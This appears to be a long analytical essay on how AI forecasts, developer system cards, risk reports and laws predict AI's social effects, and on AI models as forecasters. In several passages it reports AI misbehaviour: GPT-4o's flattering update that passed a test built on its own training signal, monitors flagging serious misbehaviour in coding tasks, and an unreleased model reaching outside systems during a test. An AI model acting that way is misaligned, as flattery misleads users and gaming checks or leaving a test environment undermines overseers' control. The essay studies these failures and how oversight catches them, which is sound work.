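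The studies are compatible because AI's average effect on a population is the effect of each conversation multiplied by the share of people who have one. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of hearing an AI's case. The result in Velez and colleagues' covert condition also depended on how often people raised the subject in ordinary use, and most people rarely ask a chatbot about economic policy. If one user in twenty had a conversation as persuasive as the one in the open condition, and the rest had none, the average shift would be about 1 point (21 ÷ 20).

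That arithmetic is only an illustration. Covert arguments may also work less well than open ones because each one is brief, or because the chatbot has to fit them into an answer about something else. If limited exposure is what holds covert persuasion back, it would be more powerful on subjects that people discuss with chatbots every day, such as their health or their marriage, but not if the hints themselves are weak.

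To predict the effect on an election, a forecaster also has to guess how many voters would agree to the open conversation. If 2% of voters agreed and their opinions moved by 21 points, average opinion would shift by about 0.4 points, which could matter in a very close race. If both parties ran equally good chatbots, the shifts might cancel out. Voters who change their minds about one policy may also well vote the same way as before.

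The small number isn't entirely reassuring, though, because one point across a whole electorate is more than most campaigns achieve. A company that quietly biased its chatbot on a single issue could also reach hundreds of millions of people without the opposition that campaigns face from one another.

### Too slow on progress, too early on consequences?

There is good evidence that forecasters underestimated AI's progress from 2022 to 2026, but weaker evidence that they overestimated its effects on society. The underestimate appears in two panels, a large survey of researchers and several kinds of test, even if most of these results come from one common mistake about the pace of language models. Today's forecasts aren't necessarily too slow as well, because panellists have seen these results and may have corrected for them, or overcorrected.

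Whether forecasts have overestimated AI's effects depends on whose forecasts we count. Hinton's advice and the election warnings did, but they are famous partly because they were dramatic. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, had marked four of its five settled predictions as missed, and all four overestimated AI. Quieter forecasters often did well. According to Todd, most of them expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

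Some forecasters underestimated adoption. Most LEAP forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. They also underestimated revenue. By most definitions, these increases in use and spending are social changes. The most prominent predictions greatly exceeded actual change only for later effects, such as lost jobs and changed votes.

It is harder to tell whether those predictions were wrong or merely early. Suppose someone predicted in 2023 that AI would eliminate a tenth of customer service jobs by 2026, and it didn't. In December 2026, that prediction would look equally wrong whether most of the losses later came between 2029 and 2035 or never came at all.

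Experts have changed their minds only a little about how large AI's effects will be. LEAP asked them in 2025, and again in spring 2026, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. The second survey came before the Millennium proofs. The small change could mean that they had already allowed for rapid progress, or that they don't think better models will change society much faster. The scale measures only the size of the impact, not whether it will be good or bad for people.

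## What do developers and regulators predict before release, and is it checked?

Most of the forecasts described so far came from researchers who meant to score them. The assessments that accompany an AI model's release are written by its developer, increasingly because a law requires it, and nobody has to check them later. One way to judge these assessments is by whether they make predictions that later evidence could show to be wrong. No evidence could contradict the ​claim that "the chatbot may affect users' relationships." A testable prediction would be "In a six-month trial, the chatbot will raise average loneliness by less than 0.05 SD."

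### The misuse OpenAI expected from GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a program that could write coherent paragraphs, and announced that the company would release only a much smaller version. OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, post abusive or fake content on social media, and send spam. It added that there might be misuses it couldn't anticipate, and that it wasn't sure it was making the right decision.

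OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November 2019, so that people could study each one before the next came out. In August, OpenAI wrote that misuse of the latest version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could change its plan to release the full model. This nearly passes the test, because OpenAI named the evidence that would change its mind, though not how much it would need.

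By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found "no strong evidence of misuse". The full model's text was also only slightly more convincing than that of the next largest version, which was already public. People in a Cornell University survey gave them credibility scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda, but not that any had done so. OpenAI released the full model. In its report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it concluded that the threat from less skilled attackers was less immediate than it had thought.

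OpenAI had not said how often the misuse would happen or when, so nine months without evident misuse don't contradict its original fears. For most of that time the public didn't have the full model. OpenAI also admitted that it couldn't see every threat. If it had a 10% chance of noticing each spam campaign, it would have had a 35% chance of missing ten campaigns in a row (0.9¹⁰).

GPT-3, the next model, was a better test because customers used it through OpenAI's own servers, so the company could see what they did. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI stopped hundreds of attempts at misuse. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with a related model, malicious code. But it also found many cases of misuse that its assessments had covered much less, such as adverts for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies.

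OpenAI's 2019 list included both spam and abuse, but OpenAI misjudged which kinds of misuse would be common. A list of possibilities can't reveal that mistake. If OpenAI had predicted in 2020 that at least half of the misuse it caught would be political, it could have checked the prediction within a year or two. The check would still have covered only the misuse it caught, and propagandists may hide better than people selling fake medicine.

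OpenAI also tested one of its safeguards, a limit on the length of GPT-3's answers. It had set the limit because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot study, the limit made little difference to how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater danger.

It was much less sure about work. It had seen very large productivity gains in tasks such as copywriting, and had seen jobs both lost and created, but wrote that it lacked "a good understanding of the net effects". This is not a prediction, but admitting that the direction is unknown is more useful to a regulator than a confident guess.

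### Hiring forecasters for GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI worried that the launch would speed up a race between AI developers, in which companies might lower their safety standards to keep up. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how the timing of the release, the publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model would affect concrete signs of such a race.

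The forecasters expected less of a race if OpenAI waited another six months or publicised the launch more quietly than GPT-3's. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not wait another six. It noted that, judging by recent launches, quiet publicity has limited effect when a model offers something new that anyone can use.

OpenAI published the direction of these forecasts but not the numbers, so outsiders can't score them. Publishing the numbers would have helped only a little, because OpenAI needed to know how much difference a delay would make. Estimating that involves forecasts for a launch that never happened, which nobody can score. The forecasters' good records are also weaker evidence than they seem, because most questions in forecasting competitions are about what will happen, not what effect a decision will have.

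Still, I think this is the best exercise of its kind in OpenAI's early record, because the company asked about specific choices while it could change them. It called the approach experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

The same document is much vaguer about work. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 or later models "may lead to the automation of certain jobs" and that it expected GPT-4 to affect even professions such as law. Neither statement gives a size or a date, and the second doesn't give a direction. OpenAI also predicted that users' overreliance on AI would increase as models became more capable and more widely used, which is easier to test. Researchers could plant errors in the answers of successive models and count how many users notice.

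More than 50 outside experts helped OpenAI look for risks in GPT-4. The company warned that its choice of experts probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms. Adding more experts from the same backgrounds would not have corrected this bias.

### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the change within days because it had made the chatbot too flattering. The chatbot also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

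OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Before releasing an update, the company ran automated tests, asked experienced staff to try the model, checked for dangerous answers, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The automated tests looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly raised flattery, and OpenAI had no test for it. The company released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

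The A/B test was also a poor check because OpenAI looked at the same kind of ratings, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, that it had used as a new training signal for the update. So OpenAI had partly trained the model to do well on the test, and the model then passed it. People also tend to prefer agreeable chatbots, as Ibrahim and colleagues found.

OpenAI made one false prediction, that the update would be "fairly subtle", and so didn't announce it. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong.

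OpenAI now thinks it should have trusted its testers' doubts about the update, and has promised to block releases over such doubts even when the metrics look good. But we only know about these doubts because the update failed. How useful such doubts are as a warning depends on how often testers also have them about updates that turn out fine.

Suppose 10% of updates are harmful, and testers object to 80% of those. If they also object to 40% of the harmless updates, an update they object to has only an 18% chance of being harmful. If they object to 5% of the harmless ones, the chance is 64%. A developer could find out which rate is closer by recording every tester's verdict before release. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its account, so it would need to record verdicts on minor updates too.

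The episode led OpenAI to add tests in October 2025 for mental health and for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. These tests check whether the model's answers follow OpenAI's policies, so a good score doesn't show that users became less dependent or less distressed.

### Two system cards from 2026

Developers now publish a system card with most major models, describing how they tested the model and what safeguards it has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It has sections on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, political bias, elections and AI-run influence campaigns, but none on jobs or learning. Its tests of professional work, like the tests of AI that reads medical scans, measure what the model can do and not what will happen to the people who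 do the work now.

Most of the hundreds of numbers in the card are test scores. In one test, a version of the model without safeguards tried to run an influence campaign, and its score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated people. Even a test on real people would not show how many voters such a campaign would reach.

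OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, reports that the model did better than its predecessor in tests of how it deals with emotional reliance in teenagers. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests and warns against treating the results as estimates of how often problems happen in ordinary use. A parent or regulator therefore can't use the scores to predict how many teenagers will become dependent on the chatbot.

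OpenAI could turn another of its results into a real prediction. It replayed more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and monitors flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra about half as often as by its predecessor. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misbehaviour when customers let it use tools. If it applied the same monitor to both models in ordinary use, it could check whether the improvement was as large there.

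Anthropic summarises the most serious dangers in words. In its September card, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) as "low", up from "very low". That rating can't be scored without a probability, and even a probability would be hard to check. If one assessor put the annual risk at 0.1% and another at 1%, the first would see about a 99% chance of ten years without a catastrophe and the second about a 90% chance, so ten such years would barely help us choose between them.

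Assessors can still check the steps in the argument, and Anthropic has revised earlier ratings on those grounds. It raised the misalignment rating in its August 2026 risk report, which covers all its models, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it more uncertain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

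rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, explains that Anthropic also raised its rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. This revision is more informative than the other because Anthropic could establish, without waiting for an attack, that its earlier rating had relied on protection that was partly missing.

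Outsiders also review some of this work. METR (2026) published two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), one of the original text and one that anticipated Anthropic's changes. For the August report, Anthropic gave one of its own models access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that this took 24 minutes, and that the model's response began with a note about its conflict of interest. Such reviews can find bad arguments and missing facts, but they can't show whether a prediction came true.

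Each developer also has a framework that determines what its system cards cover. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't sell a model with a "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that this second framework defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. That definition excludes harms that are small for each person but widespread, such as a chatbot making a hundred million people slightly lonelier.

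OpenAI has both loosened and tightened its frameworks. Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* reports critics' complaint that the company dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI began preparing a new version in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test.

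### What the law asks for

One of two relevant duties in the EU's AI Act is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which must be done by certain organisations that use AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, not by the developer of a general-purpose model. These organisations include public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance. A state school that wanted AI to mark its exams would have to describe how and how often it would use the system, who would be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff would supervise the system, and what the school would do if something went wrong.

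The school must update this if the facts change, but it doesn't have to estimate how many pupils will be harmed or report later whether they were. It also only has to list the harms, not the benefits. An AI tutor can raise exam results for some pupils and lower them for others, so a list of harms can't show whether pupils would be better off with it.

The second duty applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must test their models, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. But the code of practice that most developers use to comply requires them to assess only four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation.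 Developers must also consider whether there are other systemic risks, but they decide for themselves whether loneliness or lost jobs count.

The code does require developers to make one real forecast, of when they will have a model that reaches a higher risk level than any of their existing ones. These estimates are easy to check, but they concern AI's capabilities, not its effects on people.

The American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and to summarise their assessments when they release a new frontier model. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion of damage. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Without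 that exception, a developer would be safer making no predictions.

New York's and Illinois's laws both follow California's approach (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026; law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

| Law | Start date | Main duties | Asks about jobs, learning or loneliness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rights assessment | August 2026 in the original Act; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 | Describe likely harms to the people affected | Only as harms from a particular use |
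| EU AI Act, systemic risk | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | Not by name |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework, report incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |

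None of these laws requires a developer to estimate a model's overall effect on work, education or wellbeing, or to compare an earlier estimate with what happened. They do require some of the data needed for such a comparison. For example, if a developer predicted at most two serious incidents in a model's first year, the incident reports would show whether the prediction was right. If developers made such predictions, Illinois's auditors could check them every year.

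*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes forecasting AI's effects on society as one of the most central goals of risk assessment, and a very difficult one. This research agenda came out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It recommends field tests of AI's effects on labour, inequality, polarisation, mental health and education, starting with small controlled tests, as in drug trials. Developers would then update their forecasts as results and usage data came in.

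Song and colleagues also note that AI developers make little use of methods common in fields such as nuclear safety. These include estimating the probability of each step towards an accident and combining experts' judgments in a structured way. A developer that updates its forecasts but discards the old ones, without scoring them against what happened, will never learn how far off its first estimates usually are.

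### Were these ever meant to be forecasts?

A developer could object that this test is the wrong one for safety assessments, because their purpose is to prompt safeguards. A building inspector may likewise demand a second fire escape without predicting a fire. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company must add protection when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, without estimating how many people would otherwise be hurt.

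Scoring predictions could also make useful warnings count as errors. If OpenAI's caution in 2019 prevented a wave of fake news, its warning would look wrong because the harm never happened. And because experts have predicted social change so badly, giving a precise probability could mislead people more than saying that a harm "may" occur.

These are good reasons not to judge an assessment only by whether the feared harm happened, but safeguards also depend on predictions. OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it expected long texts to be the main problem, and it learned otherwise only because it checked. Anthropic assumed in its rating that its filters were working. To decide that a risk is "sufficiently" reduced, someone has to predict how much harm will remain, and that prediction can account for the safeguards. For example, a developer could predict how often its filters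 will miss a dangerous request, then test a random sample each month.

A developer can't know that its numerical forecasts would be misleading until somebody has scored a few. Researchers can correct inflated forecasts of experimental results only because they have scored earlier ones. Nobody can make that correction for a developer that has only written that an effect "may" happen.

The defence works best for dangers such as biological weapons, where almost everyone agrees which outcome is bad and a filter that blocks too much does limited damage. It is much weaker for companion chatbots and AI tutors, because a safeguard might itself do harm. Limiting teenagers' time with a chatbot could lead some to spend more time with their friends again but leave others with nobody to talk to. A developer that imposes the limit is predicting, whether or not it records the prediction, that the first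 effect will be larger.

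## Can better methods or AI forecasters close the gap?

Once a set of forecasts has been scored, an assessor can give more weight to forecasters who were accurate and lower the forecasts of those who usually overestimate. DellaVigna and Vivalt do both to produce what they call optimal forecasts, and show that researchers can use these to design experiments that are more likely to detect an effect. A newer option is to ask an AI model for the forecast.

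### Weighting and shrinking human forecasts

Suppose two experts forecast how much a tutoring chatbot will raise test scores. One has typically missed by 0.10 SD and now forecasts a gain of 0.16 SD. The other has typically missed by 0.20 SD and forecasts 0.36 SD. If their errors are independent, the most accurate average weights each expert by one over the square of their typical error. These weights are 100 and 25, so the first expert gets 80% of the total weight and the combined forecast is 0.20 SD (0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36).

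This weighted average typically misses by about 0.09 SD. A simple average of the two forecasts would typically miss by 0.11 SD, which is worse than using the first expert's forecast alone.

Setting these weights requires knowing how accurate each expert is. An estimate of an expert's typical error based on only five past forecasts will be off by about 30%, so an assessor with short records may do just as well weighting everyone equally.

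The next step is to shrink the forecast. Suppose that in past studies, results rose by only 0.5 SD for every 1 SD increase in the forecast, and were zero on average when the forecast was zero. The corrected forecast for the chatbot is then 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 SD. The slope of 0.5 is invented, but it is close to the halving Vivalt recommends.

The slope also determines whether uncorrected forecasts are worth using. If b is the slope of the best straight line through zero, then expanding the squared error gives:

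average squared error = average squared effect + (1 − 2b) × average squared forecast

Always forecasting zero gives an error equal to the first term alone. So when the slope is 0.5, uncorrected forecasts are no better than forecasting zero, and when it is lower they are worse. This is how Bowen's experts could know something about the interventions and still be less accurate than a null model.

Multiplying each forecast by the right slope, b, reduces the average squared error to the average squared effect minus b² times the average squared forecast. The average squared effect is the error from always forecasting zero, so the corrected forecasts can't do worse than that. For example, if effects are typically 0.10 SD and forecasts 0.12 SD, a slope of 0.5 makes the average squared error 36% lower than it would be from forecasting zero.

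But shrinking a forecast towards zero can't turn a predicted benefit into a predicted harm. If the chatbot will lower test scores, the corrected forecast of a 0.10 SD gain is closer to the truth than the original 0.20 SD, but a school relying on it would still wrongly expect the chatbot to help.

Shrinking a forecast towards a typical past effect can change its sign. Suppose past programmes raised scores by 0.06 SD on average and a forecaster predicts that the chatbot will lower them by 0.04 SD. Moving her forecast halfway to the past average turns it into a gain of 0.01 SD. This correction is sensible if the chatbot resembles those programmes, but if it doesn't, the method has removed her warning because such warnings were rarely right about different programmes.

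Weighting by accuracy can also change the sign of the average forecast. If the more accurate of the two experts had forecast a fall of 0.05 SD and the other a gain of 0.15 SD, the simple average would be a gain of 0.05 SD and the weighted average a fall of 0.01 SD. Weighting helps only if the more accurate experts are also better at judging direction. They may have been more accurate on ordinary trials because they knew that effects are usually small and positive, which won't help much with a chatbot whose effect could be positive or negative. Weighting also doesn't help when the accurate experts overlook the same channel as everyone else.

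### Simulating the people in an experiment

One way to forecast an experiment's results with an AI model is to have it answer as the participants would. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects in total.

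The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a person, the text a participant would have read, and the survey question, then asked how that person would answer. They repeated this for each version of the experiment and compared the average answers. If simulated people who read an article about recycling rated the importance of recycling at an average of 5.4 out of 7, and those who read nothing rated it at 5.1, the predicted effect of the article would be 0.3 points.

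GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. In an earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), the correlation was 0.85 across 476 effects. GPT-4's training data might have described some of the experiments, but in the 2026 version, correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the model's cutoff date. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well.

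When the researchers pooled people's forecasts, the pooled forecasts were about as accurate as GPT-4's. Pooled expert forecasts also did about as well as GPT-4 in a second set of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though correlations were lower for both. These megastudies are the better guide to how well AI would predict the effects of the interventions described earlier, such as vaccination reminders.

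GPT-4 also overestimated effects, which was the experts' main error. Its predictions were about twice as large as the real effects, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. If the slope was therefore about 0.5, GPT-4's uncorrected predictions would have been no more accurate than predicting no effect every time, despite the high correlation.

Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. This may be because people and AI make partly different mistakes. If each typically misses by 0.10 SD, their average typically misses by 0.087 SD when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, but still by 0.097 SD when it is 0.9.

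This benefit could disappear if the human forecasters consult an AI model before they answer. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. In a second study, people were more accurate on average when they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4. Even so, a regulator who wants both human and AI forecasts should probably collect the human ones first, so that they don't share the chatbot's errors.

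Survey experiments are also much simpler than releasing a chatbot. A participant reads something and answers a question a minute later, which is close to what a language model does. An AI model that can predict how someone will rate an article may not be able to predict whether she will stop phoning her sister after using a chatbot for three months.

### Forecasting from the plan of a trial

Vivalt tested more recent models on a wider range of interventions, including cash payments, school phone bans and AI tutors. The models read the plan researchers registered for a trial and forecast its results directly, instead of simulating participants. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, all first released in 2026. Each model forecast only papers released after its cutoff date, so the figures for the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, come from 862 questions in 21 papers released since May.

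Half of Astra's forecasts were off by less than 0.053 SD, but its average error was 0.098 SD because its forecasts for a few papers were very far off. The table compares squared errors on the same 862 questions, weighting each paper equally.

| Forecast | Average squared error | Reduction compared with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 | – |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 13% |
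| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 47% |

Astra's error was therefore nearly half lower than the error from forecasting zero (1 − 0.0213/0.0400). Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the trials, which no forecaster could predict. On the 538 questions where Vivalt could subtract that noise, Astra's error was 62% lower than the error from forecasting zero.

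These forecasts need much less shrinkage than GPT-4's simulations or most human forecasts. The slopes for the three newest models were 0.86, 0.90 and 0.86, so a forecast of 0.20 SD should shrink to about 0.17 or 0.18 SD instead of 0.10.

Five of the six models were also well calibrated, but GPT-5.1's 80% ranges were too narrow and contained the result only 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a reader can use the width of the range to judge which forecasts to trust less.

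It is harder to say whether Astra beats human experts at this, because nobody asked experts the same questions. Vivalt compared the models with a different benchmark, based on an older collection of studies of development programmes. The benchmark predicts each paper's result from the other papers on the same kind of programme and outcome. Effects in the older collection were larger, so Vivalt rescaled them to match. The benchmark's squared error was then 0.035, higher than Astra's 0.021, but the difference could be due to chance.

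Averaging many answers from one model is a poor substitute for averaging the forecasts of many people. When Vivalt sent Astra identical requests, Astra's forecasts changed by only 0.01 SD on average, about a tenth of its average error, so averaging them wouldn't reduce the error much.

### Had the models seen the answers?

An AI model may seem to predict a result that it has already read. To guard against this, Vivalt gave the models no internet access while they were forecasting. Vivalt also searched seminar abstracts, slides and the press for earlier mentions of each study's findings, and dropped the whole paper if any result might have been public before the evaluation period.

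Vivalt also asked the models to report any result they remembered. They reported none for the papers Vivalt kept, but recognised some from papers already dropped because their results had been disclosed earlier. This suggests the question can detect leaked results, but it may miss some.

Vivalt then removed the papers that each model had predicted best, treating those as the ones that had leaked. With up to half of the papers removed, the models still did better than a benchmark based on the average effect in other papers. A few leaks are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

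Some plans contained useful hints, such as results from a pilot. The plan for a study of discrimination by American nursing homes reported pilot results showing racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points. That study supplied 275 of Astra's 862 questions. Astra's advantage over forecasting zero was about the same when all the papers with pilot findings were removed. A developer who has run a pilot could give its results to a forecaster too.

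Relatively few of the effects were negative, which is a more serious problem for judging help or harm. A model could do well in this test by distinguishing programmes that help a lot from those that help a little, without having to identify a harmful one. Vivalt reports the size of the errors, but we can't tell from that how often the models would recognise harm.

Errors matter more when effects are small. Effects in Astra's sample were typically about 0.2 SD, so an average error of 0.098 SD leaves the direction clear in many cases. But in the trial where people gave up AI for two weeks, loneliness changed by only about 0.10 SD. For an effect that small, a typical error could lead Astra to predict no change or a change in the wrong direction.

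Models also tended to be more accurate when plans were longer, although the pattern varied between models and sources. Vivalt hopes that researchers will therefore write fuller plans. But longer plans may simply describe more predictable experiments, and a developer can't fully describe how millions of people will use a chatbot.

### Where AI forecasters go wrong

AI models can sometimes predict unwelcome effects. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) asked ten models to manage simulated bank call centres and forecast the effects of changes such as adding an AI voice agent or coaching staff. The simulator could replay the same calls with and without each change, so the researchers knew every effect exactly, which is impossible in a real company.

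Each model's average prediction had the right direction for every effect, including some that a hurried manager might get wrong. For example, coaching made more callers hang up before anyone answered, because staff in training sessions weren't answering the phone. A voice agent increased the average time staff spent on the calls that still reached them.

But the models overestimated the size of some effects. They forecast that the voice agent would increase repeat calls by 0.46 to 0.58 percentage points, compared with 0.10 in the simulation. They forecast that offering to call people back would cut waiting times by 1.1 to 5.4 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds in the simulation. Models from every developer made these errors, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed them.

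Siddiqui and Perera suggest that the models may have relied too much on the sales material available to them, which exaggerated what the products would do. That would explain why the models overestimated the benefits, but it doesn't explain as well why they also overestimated a drawback, the extra repeat calls.

The test of direction was easier than it looks. Whether callers wait longer when fewer staff are available is mostly arithmetic, and the models had detailed reports on each bank. The simulator also relied on assumptions about some effects of AI, such as how many calls a voice agent would resolve, and many of these came from published figures. A model exposed to similar figures could therefore predict the simulator's results correctly but still be wrong about a real bank.

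Real customers can respond in ways a simulator leaves out. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said a voice bot would replace 45 customer service jobs. The staff union then reported that calls were increasing, and in August the bank reversed its decision to cut the jobs.

Siddiqui and Perera also tested models on 33 real changes in organisations, such as software teams adopting AI assistants. Models that forecast better in the simulation generally did better on the real changes too (rank correlation 0.92 across 12 models). The simulation can therefore help someone choose between models, but even the best model may not reliably predict whether a change will help. Part of the correlation may also come from how well the models estimated their own uncertainty.

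More capable models can also be less accurate at some forecasts. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied forecasts of things that grow faster and faster but may suddenly stop, such as epidemics and house prices in a bubble. In a simulated strategy game, more capable models made better short-range forecasts (the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.67) but worse ones at the longest range (−0.42).

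The same reversal appeared in real data on American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962. More capable models were better at forecasting cases two weeks ahead but worse at 16 to 20 weeks. Their forecasts reflected the rapid growth but extended it too far, especially in the upper part of their ranges. When growth was steady instead of accelerating, the more capable models did better, even if the growth ended in a crash.

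When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast late-1980s Brazilian prices, its response mentioned that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. Telling models which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting reversed the pattern, so that more capable models did better again. Similar information made no difference for hyperinflation.

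These were forecasts of trends, and Vivalt found that more capable models were, if anything, better at forecasting treatment effects. But a society-wide effect also depends on how many people use a product. The number of teenagers with a companion chatbot could double every few months until schools ban the chatbot or a rival app replaces it, and the most capable models forecast this kind of growth badly. However, people who forecast AI's progress and revenue in recent years mostly expected too little growth, so a model that extrapolated the trend would often have beaten them.

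The clearest evidence that AI forecasters have blind spots about the direction of effects comes from older models. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested three models on 1,261 conclusions from 276 field experiments in leading economics journals. For each one, a model had to choose between the true conclusion, its opposite, and a statement that there was no relationship. GPT-4o, the best of the three, chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

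The researchers asked the model each question 20 times. It was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Asking a second or third time would rarely correct those mistakes, and an assessor who kept getting the same answer might even take the agreement as a reason to trust it.

Chen and colleagues link the failures to sensitive subjects such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their evidence is weak. The subject and tone of a conclusion explained less than 8% of the variation in accuracy for every model. For the most accurate version of GPT-4o, they were not jointly related to accuracy at a statistically significant level. Most of the blind spots therefore have no known cause, so it is hard to tell in advance which forecasts they will affect.

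The 78% figure may also be too high. The experiments appeared in journals between 2000 and 2024, so GPT-4o's training data could have included many of their results. The model did no worse on papers published in 2024, after its training cutoff, but economists often circulate their results for years before a journal publishes them.

### Does the skill extend to a new kind of model?

All of these tests measure whether an AI model can predict new results after learning from older ones. It clearly can when the new study resembles the old ones. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that training models on part of a collection of 210 past experiments improved their predictions for studies held out of the training. But those were still social science experiments, and a new frontier model may let people do things that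 no earlier experiment tested.

Madden (2025) argues in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* that language models succeed by filling in gaps between things they have already seen, and may fail badly in unfamiliar situations. *AI Behavioral Science* describes society as moving into "a world that is increasingly out of historical sample". If both are right, AI forecasters will be least reliable about the products that regulators most want to understand.

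Earlier technologies may nevertheless help forecasters predict the effects of an unfamiliar chatbot, because its users still have only 24 hours in a day, friends who expect replies and exams to pass. An AI forecaster that has read about telephones, television and the early internet may know more than any single expert about how people fit a new technology into their lives.

The balance between opposing channels can change with each model, even if the channels stay the same. A forecaster who relied on METR's first trial of AI coding tools would probably have wrongly predicted the direction of the effect in its second. Reading more trials of older models doesn't solve this problem, and could make it worse if the forecaster treats their results as settled.

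A test of whether better methods or AI forecasters can close the gap should score forecasts only on trials where theories disagreed about the direction of the effect. Before the results were known, someone other than the forecasters would read each trial's plan and write down any credible reasons to expect benefit or harm. Only trials with credible reasons for both would count. Experts, members of the public and AI models would then each estimate the probability that the effect is positive and give a range for its size.

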